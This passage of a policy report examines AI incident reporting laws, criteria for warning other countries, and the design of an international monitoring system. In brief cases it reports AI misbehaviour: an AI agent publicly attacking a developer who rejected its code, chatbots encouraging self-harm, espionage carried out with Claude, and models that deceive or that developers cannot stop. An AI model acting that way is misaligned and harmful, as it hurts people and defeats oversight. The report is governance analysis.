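Schwab and colleagues argue that nobody can enforce a reporting duty unless it has a recipient, a trigger, a deadline and a consequence for failing to report. Nineteen of the 27 provisions set no such consequence. In India this is partly deliberate, as the government's guidelines propose a national incident database with no threat of penalty, in the hope that companies will be more open. Australia is planning tougher penalties after the Medicare case, on the opposite assumption. There is little evidence yet about which approach works better for AI.

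Several countries route AI incidents through reporting systems they already had for cyberattacks, financial crime or data breaches. This is quick, because the regulator already knows the companies and has power over them. But an AI failure that involves no data breach, service outage or suspicious payment may not trigger any report, however much harm it does. Israel's anti-money-laundering authority has partly addressed this by telling financial firms to report suspicions involving generative AI or faked video and audio.

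### What goes into a report

Governments can compare reports from different countries only if those countries collect similar information. In 2025 the OECD published a common reporting framework with 29 criteria, intended as a global benchmark. The framework is voluntary and uses the OECD's definition of an AI incident.

Sidhu and colleagues compare the OECD's form with the European Commission's template. The OECD asks how people were using the system, how much it did by itself and whether several AI systems were interacting. It also asks whether AI directly caused the harm or only contributed to it, and offers categories of cause such as human error, intentional misuse and overreliance on the system. The Commission asks mainly for details that identify the product, including its serial number and software version. It also asks "What went wrong with the system?" but leaves the definitive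 cause for a later report.

The forms also differ in which victims they cover. The Commission's template focuses on users, while the OECD's covers groups such as children and businesses. The OECD's approach suits cross-border cases better because many victims may never have used the system that harmed them. For example, a stranger abroad may have used it to edit their photographs.

A company with a two-day deadline may not yet know what caused the failure, so a longer form could force it to guess. A short first report followed by a fuller one would avoid this while still allowing an early warning. Sidhu and colleagues do not specify how much the first report should contain.

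### Do the duties catch real incidents?

Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, looked for signs of reporting in 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026. They began with 1,365 records in the AI Incident Database and removed those they considered irrelevant, including scams and other deliberate misuse. They used software to search the remaining records for keywords suggesting that a company had followed particular rules. They found no evidence of a formal report in 82.9% of the cases where they judged the EU's serious-incident rule relevant.

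The 82.9% figure measures how little reporting the public can see, not how often companies broke the law. The EU adopted the AI Act only in June 2024, so many of the incidents happened before anyone had a duty to report them, and others happened outside Europe. Companies may also have told regulators privately.

The study also found that companies' own monitoring had detected 24 of the 480 incidents, or 5%. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and lawsuits revealed the rest. The true share is probably higher, because problems that companies find and fix quietly may never appear in a public database. But even if it were much higher, companies would still learn of many incidents from others, and couldn't report them until then.

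Another of the study's results is weaker than it looks. Of the incidents that companies caught themselves, 87.5% showed at least partial compliance with the EU's monitoring rule, compared with 5.3% of the others. Mumtaz and colleagues present this as a sign that internal monitoring improves compliance, but a large gap was almost inevitable because they had used how each incident was discovered as one of their indicators that monitoring existed.

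Even if companies reported everything, the number of reports would be hard to interpret because, as Mengesha and colleagues point out, it rises both with the number of people using a system and with how often use leads to harm. If use of a chatbot doubles and harm triples, for example, the harm per use has risen by half. A regulator who saw only the number of reports could not tell whether the chatbot had become more harmful or was just being used more.

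They tried their method on conversations in which chatbots encouraged self-harm by American users or failed to discourage it. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but they estimated that the 12 entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful conversations. Nearly all of these conversations came from entries that described many cases. A government that only counted entries would have seen a sixfold rise but not how many conversations were involved.

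### Eight criteria for warning other countries

None of these laws settles when an incident in one country should become other countries' concern. Gomez and colleagues propose eight criteria for deciding this, which they chose from 27 candidates after studying rules on disease outbreaks, banking and cybersecurity. An assessor works through the criteria in order:

1. Was AI a cause of the incident? If not, discard it. If the evidence is weak, keep the incident under review while looking for more.
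2. Does the incident belong to an excluded area, such as military use? If so, discard it.
3. Has AI given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon? Have the weights of a dangerous model been stolen and not contained? Is the developer unable to confirm that it can stop its system? If the answer to any of these is yes, escalate at once, even if nobody has been harmed.
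4. Does the incident share a cause with other recent ones? If so, assess them together.
5. Has it caused a recognised type of harm, and has that harm reached level 4 ("severe") or level 5 ("catastrophic") on a five-level scale? If so, escalate.
6. Has it caused confirmed harm in two or more countries? If so, escalate. If it is still spreading across borders, escalate when other countries must help to contain it or the harm is irreversible, and otherwise send an alert.
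7. Has it done permanent damage that affects other countries, even though it is no longer spreading? If so, escalate.
8. Was it a near miss that could have caused severe harm, and could the same failure happen elsewhere? If so, send an alert.

Escalating an incident means countries need to coordinate their response. An alert means they should share information or offer help. An incident that meets none of the conditions is discarded, though national authorities may still act on it.

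To group related incidents, assessors look back about 30 days for a shared technical cause, such as a fault in the same model. They look back about 60 days for a similar use or group of victims, and about 90 days for the same behaviour in different companies' models. The longer periods allow time to notice a connection between companies.

### The ten test incidents

Gomez and colleagues applied the criteria to ten incidents. They escalated five, sent alerts for two and discarded three.

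| Incident | Outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| State-sponsored espionage using Claude | Escalate | Immediate trigger |
| Sexualised images made with Grok | Escalate | Many related harms in at least 12 jurisdictions |
| Exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Alert | Researchers found it before any known misuse |
| Psychological harm from chatbots | Escalate | Same pattern across providers, with reported deaths |
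| AI agent that publicly attacked a software developer who had rejected its code | Alert | Limited harm, but other agents could do the same |
| Alleged ricin plot in India | Discard | No confirmed use of AI |
| Israeli military targeting systems | Discard | Military use |
| Tumbler Ridge shooting, after OpenAI had banned the attacker's account | Discard | AI did not cause the attack |
| Influence campaign funded by Russian military intelligence | Escalate | Linked incidents in several countries |
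| Russian-linked websites built to influence what AI models learn | Escalate | Spread across providers and hard to reverse |

The Moltbook case shows what the near-miss criterion is for. Security researchers got into Moltbook's database in under three minutes and found about 1.5 million access tokens for AI agents, some of which could make payments. The company secured the database within hours, so the known harm was small. But other agent platforms might have had the same weakness, and an alert would have given them a reason to check.

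#### Why the espionage case escalates

In the espionage case, which Anthropic reported in November 2025, a group linked to China used Claude against critical infrastructure in several countries. Anthropic could see what Claude had done, so there was good evidence that AI was a cause. Gomez and colleagues escalated the case immediately.

It isn't obvious why they did so at that stage. The campaign didn't involve stolen weights or any of the listed weapons, and Anthropic was able to stop it. The later criteria would probably have led to the same outcome, since confirmed break-ins in just two countries would have been enough to meet them.

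Early escalation would have let the victims' governments compare evidence, instead of each perhaps treating the break-in on its own territory as an isolated crime.

#### Why the ricin case is discarded

In November 2025, Indian authorities arrested suspects over an alleged plot to use ricin, a poison. They seized chemicals and found evidence that someone had scouted possible targets. The accused was a qualified doctor who already knew some toxicology, and there was no public evidence that AI played any part. Gomez and colleagues therefore discarded the case at the first criterion.

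They also considered a version in which AI had given confirmed help with making the poison. That version calls for immediate escalation, even though the police stopped the plot before anyone was hurt. The outcome therefore depends on whether AI is confirmed to have helped, and the evidence would probably be in a suspect's chat history. Only the police and the AI provider would have access to that history, and they might be in different countries.

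Discarding the case is questionable even under the framework's own rules. Assessors are supposed to keep a case under review when the evidence about AI's role is weak, and here AI's role was unknown. Gomez and colleagues recognise the difficulty and suggest that suspected weapons cases may need a "hold for investigation" category. That would be better, because a discarded case gives nobody a reason to ask the provider for its records.

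### Four faults in the current rules

Gomez and colleagues also compared their criteria with the EU AI Act and SB 53 and found four faults that could leave serious incidents unreported.

#### Waiting for confirmed harm

Most triggers in both laws apply only after someone has been harmed. If a thief steals a model's weights, SB 53 requires a report only once the theft has led to death or injury. Gomez and colleagues say property damage also counts, but the clause that Sidhu and colleagues quote does not include it. The developer would probably know about the theft but might never learn what the thief did with the model on a private computer abroad.

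Public health rules avoid this problem for the most dangerous diseases. A country must notify the World Health Organization of a single case of smallpox without waiting to see how many people die. SB 53's clause on deceptive models similarly doesn't require confirmed harm.

Early triggers will produce some false alarms, so Gomez and colleagues would limit them to cases where there is little time to act, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and nobody can see both the danger and its results.

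#### Judging each incident alone

Neither law has a working method for adding up small incidents with a common cause. SB 53 refers to "a single incident", and the EU's law acknowledges that harm can spread but does not explain how to detect a pattern. For example, millions of images made with Grok are a serious harm, even though each one might rank as minor or moderate.

The EU already handles this better in finance. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires banks and other financial firms to assess the total effect of related computer failures. Doing the same for AI would be harder when a pattern spans several providers, because no single company would have all the reports.

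#### Thresholds that are too vague or too high

One EU trigger for reporting is an "infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights". A company must work out which laws apply and whether its system has broken them, possibly within days, and two careful companies could easily reach different answers.

SB 53's threshold for catastrophe is much clearer, at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage, but it is very high. Gomez and colleagues give the example of a data breach that affects 10,000 people and causes documented psychological harm, which would fall well short. However, the threshold does not apply to every report. Even a single injury must be reported if it results from stolen weights or from a developer losing control of its model.

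DORA takes a middle course. Its thresholds for an incident include more than 100,000 clients affected, a duration of more than 24 hours, and costs of more than €100,000. A firm can check these numbers quickly and doesn't have to wait for a disaster before reporting.

#### Harm with no clear beginning or end

OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or more than half a million people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The estimate doesn't establish that ChatGPT caused those signs. But if a chatbot does make some people's symptoms worse, the harm continues from week to week, with no single event to trigger a report. A rule that treated this harm as one incident would keep it escalated indefinitely.

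Gomez and colleagues propose setting a normal level and reporting unusual changes, as banks do with losses from fraud. Suppose 0.07% of a chatbot's 800 million weekly users, or 560,000 people, show signs of a crisis. If the company gains 200 million users and the share stays the same, the number rises to 700,000, although the risk to each user has not changed. If the share instead rises to 0.1% with no new users, the number reaches 800,000, and that increase should prompt a report.

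Deciding what rate counts as normal is difficult. If each company sets its own threshold, a company with a harmful product could treat a high rate as acceptable. Companies also measure different things. Anthropic has studied how often conversations with Claude could leave people less able to judge reality or make their own decisions. These categories overlap with OpenAI's but don't match them. Regulators would need common definitions before they could compare the two companies' results.

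### How reliable is the test?

Ten incidents are enough to find flaws in the criteria but far too few to show how accurate the criteria are. Gomez and colleagues designed the criteria, picked the incidents and judged the results themselves. Nobody had independently decided which incidents deserved an international response, so the researchers had nothing to check their results against. Two of the ten incidents also overlap, because the websites built to influence AI models were part of the wider Russian campaign. The researchers acknowledge that other assessors might reach different conclusions and recommend exercises that involve outside groups.

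The paper's two versions score the Grok images differently. In the shorter version, the images reach the threshold for severe harm once assessors count them together. In the longer one, they score only level 3, and the case escalates because the harm crossed borders. The outcome is the same, but the difference would matter for a similar case confined to one country.

The longer version is also inconsistent about military AI. It states that the framework excludes no areas, yet it discards the Israeli targeting systems because they are military. Gomez and colleagues estimate that this case would otherwise have had the highest severity of the ten. They suggest at least recording such cases and referring them elsewhere.

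The first criterion can also exclude cases where a warning would be valuable. Gomez and colleagues use the Tumbler Ridge shooting to argue that companies should sometimes give a warning before anyone is harmed. But their framework excludes the case because ChatGPT was not a cause of the danger, even though someone might have noticed the danger there. An American company had information that could have interested Canadian police, and the framework provides no way to pass it on.

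The Medicare case might fail for a different reason. The known harm was limited and no longer spreading, and the victims were all in Australia. The criteria give weight to harm in several countries, but not to a developer in one country harming people in another. Unless assessors decided that the agent had come close to causing severe harm, they would probably discard the case, and the Australian government would hear about it only if OpenAI chose to tell them. Adding a rule that the victims' government must always be told would fix this.

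Even good criteria can't be applied without evidence. Gomez and Machado note in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that some state influence campaigns left no trace in any AI developer's systems. Intelligence agencies and journalists uncovered them. Combining every provider's records would not have revealed those campaigns, so an assessor would also need information from outside the industry.

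The test is also weak evidence about false alarms, because the researchers chose mostly prominent and serious cases. Schwab and colleagues cite the AI Incident Database's count of 362 incidents recorded in 2025. If half of them led to escalation, as in the test, governments would receive about 180 calls a year for a coordinated response, or one every two days. The real share would presumably be much lower. To estimate it, several teams could apply the criteria to a random sample from the database without knowing one another's answers.

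## What would an international monitoring system need?

Rules for warning other countries help only if somebody receives the reports, checks them and knows whom to call. Suppose hospitals in Ghana and Portugal each find that someone has copied their patient records, using attack software that an AI model seems to have written. The attacker rented a machine in Singapore and used an American provider's model through a reseller. Each hospital calls its own police, who don't know about the attack on the other hospital.

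### Seven jobs, from first report to final review

An international system would first have to collect both reports in a form that lets someone notice they are similar. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) lists seven choices that shape a reporting system: its purpose, who reports to whom, which incidents count, whether harm must already have occurred, whether reporting is compulsory, whether reporters can stay anonymous, and what happens to a report afterwards. Some of these choices involve trade-offs. For example, a hospital employee might be willing to report only anonymously, but then nobody can contact them to check the details.

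The staff who receive the reports would have to confirm them, because early reports can be wrong about scale, as the FBI's first alert about ARTEX may have been. They would ask the hospitals for copies of the attack software and the provider for its account records.

If the records identify the model, testers can check whether it would do the same thing again. They need the exact version the attacker used, with the same safeguards, and they have to enter the recorded instructions many times because the output varies. If the model writes working attack software in 30 of 100 attempts, the attacker's result was not a rare accident. The testers would then try the same instructions on other companies' models.

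Meanwhile, investigators use the hospitals' logs to find the host in Singapore, the host's records to find a customer, and the provider's records to find the reseller. They may need a separate legal order at each step.

Someone has to warn other hospitals before the investigators finish, which requires knowing which hospitals have the same weakness. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, which summarises a meeting of 36 experts in December 2025, notes that investigators often can't determine which AI system was involved or where else people are using it.

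Someone also has to coordinate the response. If the host switches off the attacker's machine before the Portuguese police have copied its disk, the evidence may disappear. If everyone waits for the police, the attacker may reach a third hospital. People make these decisions better when they have practised. The Future Society points out that aviation and nuclear safety require regular emergency exercises, while many organisations' plans for AI incidents remain untested.

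Finally, a review should establish what went wrong and publish the lessons, without exposing patients or explaining how to repeat the attack.

| Job | Data | Legal power | Skills and equipment | Who has them now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect reports | What happened, where, and which AI system | To require reports and send them abroad | Common form, secure database, several languages | A few national regulators; the OECD, from news reports |
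| Confirm them | Victims' logs and providers' account records | To demand records | Digital forensics | Providers, police and security companies, each for part of the evidence |
| Test the model | The exact version and the recorded instructions | To demand access to the model | AI and hacking experts, powerful computers, a secure laboratory | Providers; AI safety institutes, mostly with the provider's consent; the EU AI Office |
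| Trace the source | Hosts' and providers' customer records | Court orders or similar powers in each country | Investigators and translators | National police |
| Warn those exposed | Who uses the affected system | To share confidential findings | Contacts on call at all hours, secure messaging | National cyber response teams, mainly for software flaws |
| Coordinate a response | Who can stop what, and how fast | To suspend accounts and seize machines | Practised plans | Police and response teams, case by case |
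| Learn from the case | Causes, and which measures worked | To obtain evidence and publish findings | Safety investigators | Companies and researchers, when they choose to |

Most of the skills in the table already exist somewhere. The legal powers are scarcer and stop at national borders. Often, one body has the skills and another has the powers. The Future Society observes that AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, have the greatest technical expertise but no enforcement powers. Companies give them early access voluntarily, and might stop if the institutes could also punish them. Regulators can punish companies but often lack the staff to understand what the companies disclose. The Future Society proposes keeping the two roles separate and creating formal links between them.

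### How many people would it take?

Keeping one person at a desk around the clock takes about five people if each works 35 hours a week (168 hours in a week ÷ 35 = 4.8). A monitoring system with three such desks, perhaps one to receive reports, one to check technical evidence and one to contact governments, would need about 15 people (3 × 4.8 = 14.4), not including investigators.

Even 15 is a little low, because people take holidays, fall ill and need training. If each person is available for 44 weeks a year, the three desks need about 17 people (14.4 × 52 ÷ 44). Offices in three time zones could instead share one desk, each covering eight hours a day. They would still need 4.8 people between them, but nobody would have to work at night.

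The desks might not be busy. The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025. If the desks received only those, and each took four hours to check, the work would take 1,448 hours, less than one person's working year of 1,540. Most of the other staff would be there so that someone is always available to answer.

Compulsory reporting could quickly increase the staff needed. At 20,000 reports a year, spending four hours checking each one would occupy about 52 people. Serious cases need more time. If each took four specialists six weeks, 20 a year would require another 11 people. These workloads are invented, but they suggest that a small alert service is affordable and that its cost depends mainly on how much staff must investigate.

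### The bodies that already exist

The government institutes have their own network, which began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and has since changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its ten founding members included the United States, Britain, Japan and Kenya, but not China. The network helps its members compare methods and results, but it can't make a company hand over a model. When the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 together, they were limited by how its Chinese developer hosted it.

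The European Union's AI Office has stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has allowed the EU to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers, The Next Web reported that month. In the hospital case, the office could demand information from the American provider if the company sold its model in Europe. The office would have much less power over the reseller, and it has no duty to warn Ghana.

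The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor covers incidents worldwide, but it finds them mainly by searching news articles, so it could not have picked up the Medicare break-in before it became public. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) explains that the OECD designed its common reporting framework so that the monitor could also support mandatory and voluntary reports. That would help only if governments passed on the reports they receive.

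The United Nations has a 40-member scientific panel on AI that assesses research and publishes reports. It also runs a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026. According to the European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), this was the first time all UN members had gathered specifically to discuss the subject. The panel and the dialogue can help governments agree on the dangers, but neither is responsible for handling individual incidents.

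Police and cyber response teams are more useful in an emergency. Interpol connects the police of 196 countries through a secure messaging system, though its staff can't make arrests or seize computers. National cyber response teams already warn one another about software flaws and attacks, often within hours. They would be well placed to alert other hospitals, but they have little experience judging whether a model itself is at fault.

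### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have agreed to warn each other about AI incidents, but they have published very little about how they will do it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed the idea to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September 2026. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the proposal left out American controls on chip exports, one of the main disputes between the two countries. Six days after the proposal, both governments announced a channel for AI-related incidents and further talks in November, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (ABC News, 2026).

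On 10 November Bessent still described the channel as a plan. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff it, what would trigger a warning or how the other side should respond. Bessent had said warnings should be swift but had not given a deadline.

The two presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Voice of America noted that month that no written statement released after the talks included this second agreement. Neither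 agreement specifies the channel's triggers, staff or response times.

| Question | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Will there be a channel? | Both governments have agreed to one |
| What triggers a warning? | "Serious" incidents, with no public definition |
| Who answers? | Not public |
| How quickly? | Promptly, with no public deadline |
| What happens next? | Not public |

The definition of a serious incident matters. The original proposal covered incidents related to national security, while Bessent later spoke of serious incidents involving either country's models. It is unclear how either description would apply to hackers of unknown nationality who use a downloaded Chinese model to attack a South Korean bank. China might not know about the attack, and South Korea is not part of the arrangement.

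The system would also need to issue warnings quickly. Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates took over one company's cloud systems in about three hours. A warning the next day could not have saved that company, though it might have helped the next target.

China and the United States have some experience with hotlines. Lawfare describes a direct line dating from 1998 and a military one added in 2008. American officials reportedly used the military line in 2020 to reassure China during a war scare. But a hotline works only if the other side answers, and in February 2023 China declined a call from the American defence secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

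EconoTimes also cites Christopher LaRoche, who warns in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one country could mistake a technical failure for an attack. This risk is the best argument for the channel. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese power company by accident, someone could explain what had happened in a quick call. Even a channel with vague rules might prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, but it could not do the seven jobs the hospitals need done.

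### Proposals for something larger

In May 2026 The Future Society proposed six pillars for handling AI incidents across borders, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *The Case for Cross-Border AI Incident Infrastructure*. Governments, international bodies and AI companies would share the work of detecting, preparing for and responding to incidents, without depending on one central agency. The Future Society campaigns for common reporting, secure ways to share information, early warnings and coordinated responses.

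Its earlier meeting produced practical suggestions that fit this approach. Countries could keep their own reporting systems as long as the systems can exchange data. An independent intermediary could collect sensitive reports from companies and governments, remove identifying details and share the lessons, as similar centres already do in cybersecurity. AI companies could also agree in advance on conditions for automatically halting a system, as stock exchanges do for suspending trading during a crash.

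A distributed system would be easier to set up than a new global agency and would preserve existing expertise, but it might leave no one in charge. If a Portuguese response team, an American provider and the Singapore police all expect another organisation to coordinate, the attacker gains time. The system would therefore need a rule for choosing who leads each case.

An older proposal has a different purpose. Mulgan, Malone and colleagues (2023), in *The Case for a Global AI Observatory (GAIO), 2023*, suggested a body modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which summarises climate research for governments. The observatory would have six areas of work:

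- a standard global database of AI incidents
- a registry of the AI systems with the largest social and economic effects
- shared data on AI spending, uses and locations
- working groups on how AI affects jobs, education, media and healthcare
- model laws and policy options for governments
- an annual report, with forecasts for the next two or three years

The database and the registry would have helped the hospitals most, because they could reveal related cases and show where else people were using the same system. The observatory's other proposed work is research and advice, some of which the UN's scientific panel now provides. Mulgan and colleagues recognise that the observatory would have to work much faster than the climate panel, whose major assessments take years. They do not give the observatory the power to demand a company's records or investigate an attack.

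On 21 September 2026, leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) on the Finnish president's website. They ask governments to share reports of serious safety incidents, and UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring countries together when models reach agreed levels of ability. By 6 November, 30 countries and the EU had endorsed the call, according to The Future Society.

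*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed to the UN Security Council that countries begin with small agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. They would then build ways to check one another's compliance, and after that a global alert system. There is a good case for starting the alert system earlier, because warnings can be useful even without compliance checks.

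In November six countries and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) includes a promise to publish the non-sensitive results of model tests in a public repository, using a standard format. That would help testers compare models after an incident.

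Canada's published version of the declaration lists transparency, incident reporting and risk management as urgent priorities, and the Élysée's version, *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), adds verification. The French safety group CeSIA says the declaration lacks enforcement power (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). Neither the United States nor China was among the six countries that signed on 9 November.

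A new institution with its own powers would face the greatest political obstacles. In September Trump told the UN that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Chatham House, a British research institute, suggests that existing organisations could adopt emergency procedures without a new treaty. The Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks to the global financial system, could prepare for financial shocks involving AI, and the UN's digital technology office could write procedures for cross-border incidents.

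Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) also argues that governments respond best to a crisis when they already have institutions, experts and monitoring to build on. A modest alert service could therefore be useful in a later crisis, even if it handled few cases at first.

### Four precedents

Governments already monitor other dangers that cross borders. The budgets below are approximate and cover different things, so they are more useful for comparing scale than value for money.

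| Precedent | Powers | Budget | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Health Organization (WHO) alert rules | Countries must report possible international emergencies; WHO can question them but not punish them | $4.2 billion for all WHO work in 2026–27 | Eight international emergencies declared from 2009 to 2024, some of them late |
| Nuclear inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Inspectors visit sites, take samples and install cameras where countries have agreed | €150 million a year for inspection work | Thousands of inspections; missed Iraq's secret programme before 1991 |
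| Nuclear-test detection | Stations detect explosions; no on-site inspections until the treaty takes effect | $130 million a year | Detected all six of North Korea's announced tests |
| Financial intelligence units | Banks must report suspicious transactions; national units analyse and exchange them | National; $190 million for the American unit in 2024 | Millions of reports, few of which lead to investigations |

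#### Disease alerts

The World Health Organization's (WHO) International Health Regulations give a government 48 hours to assess a suspicious outbreak and another 24 to notify WHO if it could be an international emergency. WHO can also act on news stories and other unofficial reports by asking the government concerned for confirmation, which is due within 24 hours. On 1 January 2020, WHO asked China about a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan. China replied on 3 January, and WHO had no way to penalise the delay.

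Governments have a reason not to report dangers they find. After South Africa reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus in November 2021, many countries banned flights from southern Africa within days. Likewise, a government's companies might lose customers if it reported a dangerous AI model. Offering help to countries that report promptly would reduce this problem.

Evidence of AI misuse is harder to obtain than evidence of a disease outbreak. A doctor in any country can take a sample from a patient, and a laboratory can identify the virus. When someone misuses a hosted AI model, the main evidence is usually in one company's records. Victims of an attack may have no sign that AI was involved, and a government may itself have ordered the attack.

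#### Nuclear inspection

IAEA inspectors count nuclear material and seal containers so they can tell if anyone has opened them. They missed Iraq's secret programme partly because they focused on the sites Iraq had declared. Many countries have since agreed to give inspectors wider access. In 1992 the inspectors found that North Korea's account of its plutonium did not match their samples, but they could not stop the country from building a bomb.

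A model's weights would be harder to track than plutonium, which is rare and hard to produce. Stealing plutonium also reduces the stock, while copying weights leaves the original in place. Inspectors might be able to monitor the large data centres that train models, perhaps with the help of chip location checks, but they could not visit every computer that might run a downloaded model.

#### Listening for nuclear tests

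More than 300 stations around the world monitor for nuclear tests by detecting vibrations in the ground and oceans, low-frequency sound, and radioactive particles. Every member country can see the data, so none has to trust another's account. Governments built this network even though the treaty banning nuclear tests has not taken effect, as several countries, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. Governments may also be able to start an AI alert system before a treaty exists.

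Seismic stations can detect a nuclear explosion in another country whether or not the government responsible admits to it. No comparable system would detect AI misuse, because a model running on a private computer produces no signal that a distant station could pick up.

#### Suspicious payments

Financial intelligence units are the closest parallel to AI monitoring. A bank looks for suspicious behaviour among its own customers and reports it to the national unit, which combines reports from many banks and can ask its counterparts abroad for information. An AI provider could similarly report suspicious accounts to a national unit, which might then notice that an account banned by one provider belongs to the same group as an account at another.

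A monitoring system can produce too many reports, as the financial sector's experience shows. American financial companies filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 financial year. Europol found in 2017 that only about 10% of such reports in the EU led to further investigation. AI providers would have the same incentive to over-report as banks, which risk a penalty if they miss a criminal but usually not if they report an innocent customer.

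The law also generally requires banks to check who their customers are, and a payment usually leaves a record at both ends. AI providers lack this advantage, and when someone runs a downloaded model, there is no provider to file a report.

An international system for monitoring AI could combine the strongest parts of the financial and health systems. Providers would report serious cases to a national unit, as banks do, and national units would have to warn one another by a deadline, as governments must warn WHO. The system would still need reports from victims to find misuse of downloaded models.

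### Would governments share their secrets?

Governments have good reasons to hide AI incidents. A report might reveal a weakness in their defences or how their spies learned of an attack. A government that ordered the attack won't report it. The system must therefore also accept evidence from victims, companies and researchers, as WHO accepts unofficial reports. Companies, not governments, first disclosed many of the known espionage cases involving AI.

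A useful warning can also leave out many details, including how an intelligence agency discovered the attack. The hospitals only need to know how to recognise it and close the gap. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in EconoTimes, suggests that the United States and China begin with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive, but warns that distrust could hinder even these.

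Governments can compare some evidence without showing it to each other. Suppose Portugal and Ghana each have a list of internet addresses that attackers have used. They turn each address into a number, *x*. Portugal raises its numbers to a secret power, *a*, and Ghana raises its own to a different secret power, *b*. They exchange the results, and each country raises the numbers it receives to its own secret power. If both lists contain the same address, the final numbers match, because (*x*ᵃ)ᵇ = (*x*ᵇ)ᵃ. Each calculation keeps only the remainder after division by a very large prime number, which makes it impractical to work out the secret powers from the results.

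The two countries would learn which addresses were on both their lists without revealing the rest. Either country could still leave out an address it wanted to hide. A dishonest country could also fill its list with guesses to find out what the other knows, so they would need to limit the number of entries.

An international monitoring system is likely to work better for crime and accidents than for espionage, because governments have less reason to keep them secret. Governments have little reason to protect a criminal who steals patient records, and they might admit to an accident to avoid being mistaken for an attacker. But they would probably keep the theft of a military model secret.

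### Could repressive governments exploit the data?

Governments have already abused systems for sharing police and financial information. In July 2021, Morocco detained Idris Hasan, a Uyghur activist, after Interpol issued a red notice at China's request. A red notice asks police worldwide to locate and provisionally arrest someone. Interpol's constitution forbids it to take part in political cases, and it cancelled the notice the following month, but Hasan remained in detention for more than three years.

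In 2020 Serbia's financial intelligence unit asked banks for the records of dozens of civil society groups, journalists and other people. UN human rights experts criticised it for misusing laws against terrorist financing.

AI records could be even more revealing, because people discuss their health, politics and plans with chatbots. A government might claim that an exile had used AI for hacking and ask for the exile's conversations. If a warning showed how a provider had detected the government's own agents, the government could also change their methods.

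The simplest protection is to separate warnings from personal data. Every country could receive a description of an attack and instructions for stopping it. Police who wanted a name or a conversation would still have to make a formal legal request, which a court or an independent official could refuse. Warnings about surveillance should go to the country where the targets live, not to the government that appears to be watching them. The system should also log every request and let outside reviewers suspend a country that abuses it.

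These protections would slow down investigations, sometimes enough for a criminal to escape. They would also leave police in a repressive country with less help, even when the victims are ordinary people. Excluding such countries completely would be worse, because their hospitals need warnings too and their hosting providers may hold the evidence. But names are much harder to take back than technical warnings, so it makes sense to share names more cautiously.

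### Countries without their own experts

Ghana's hospital would gain little from a warning that nobody there could use. Staffing a desk around the clock in each of 190 countries would take about 950 people, while six regional desks would need about 30. With regional desks, each country could manage with an official who is always on call, perhaps in its existing cyber response team, and a law that lets investigators preserve evidence quickly.

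Regional teams could lend specialists to test a model or examine a damaged system. Countries would have to agree in advance on who pays and whether foreign experts can see patient records, since there would be no time to negotiate during an attack. The September leaders' call asks for countries in every region to have access to expertise and trusted evaluation, but it sets aside no money. The Future Society wants international institutions to fund this work. It also suggests adding standard codes for AI to existing reports, such as those hospitals send to health authorities, which would cost far less than building a separate system.

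Poorer countries may worry that rich ones will use safety as a reason to deny them technology. Pakistan's foreign minister warned against this at the Security Council in September. Pakistan is a founding member of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Roytburg describes the organization as a way for China to offer AI to the developing world.

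If China's organisation and the Western-led institutes each built their own alert system, the Ghanaian hospital might report to one and the Portuguese hospital to the other. Nobody would connect the two break-ins unless the systems exchanged reports. The channel between Washington and Beijing could eventually carry such warnings, but the two governments would first have to agree to include incidents in other countries.

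## How much harm would monitoring prevent?

A warning system is worth building only if it prevents harm that would otherwise happen. Many of the crimes people now commit with AI are older than AI. Scammers ran fake dating profiles before they had chatbots, and hackers stole patient records before they had AI agents. If a provider bans a scammer who then goes back to typing messages by hand, the ban prevents only the extra fraud that AI would have made possible.

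### The harm that AI adds

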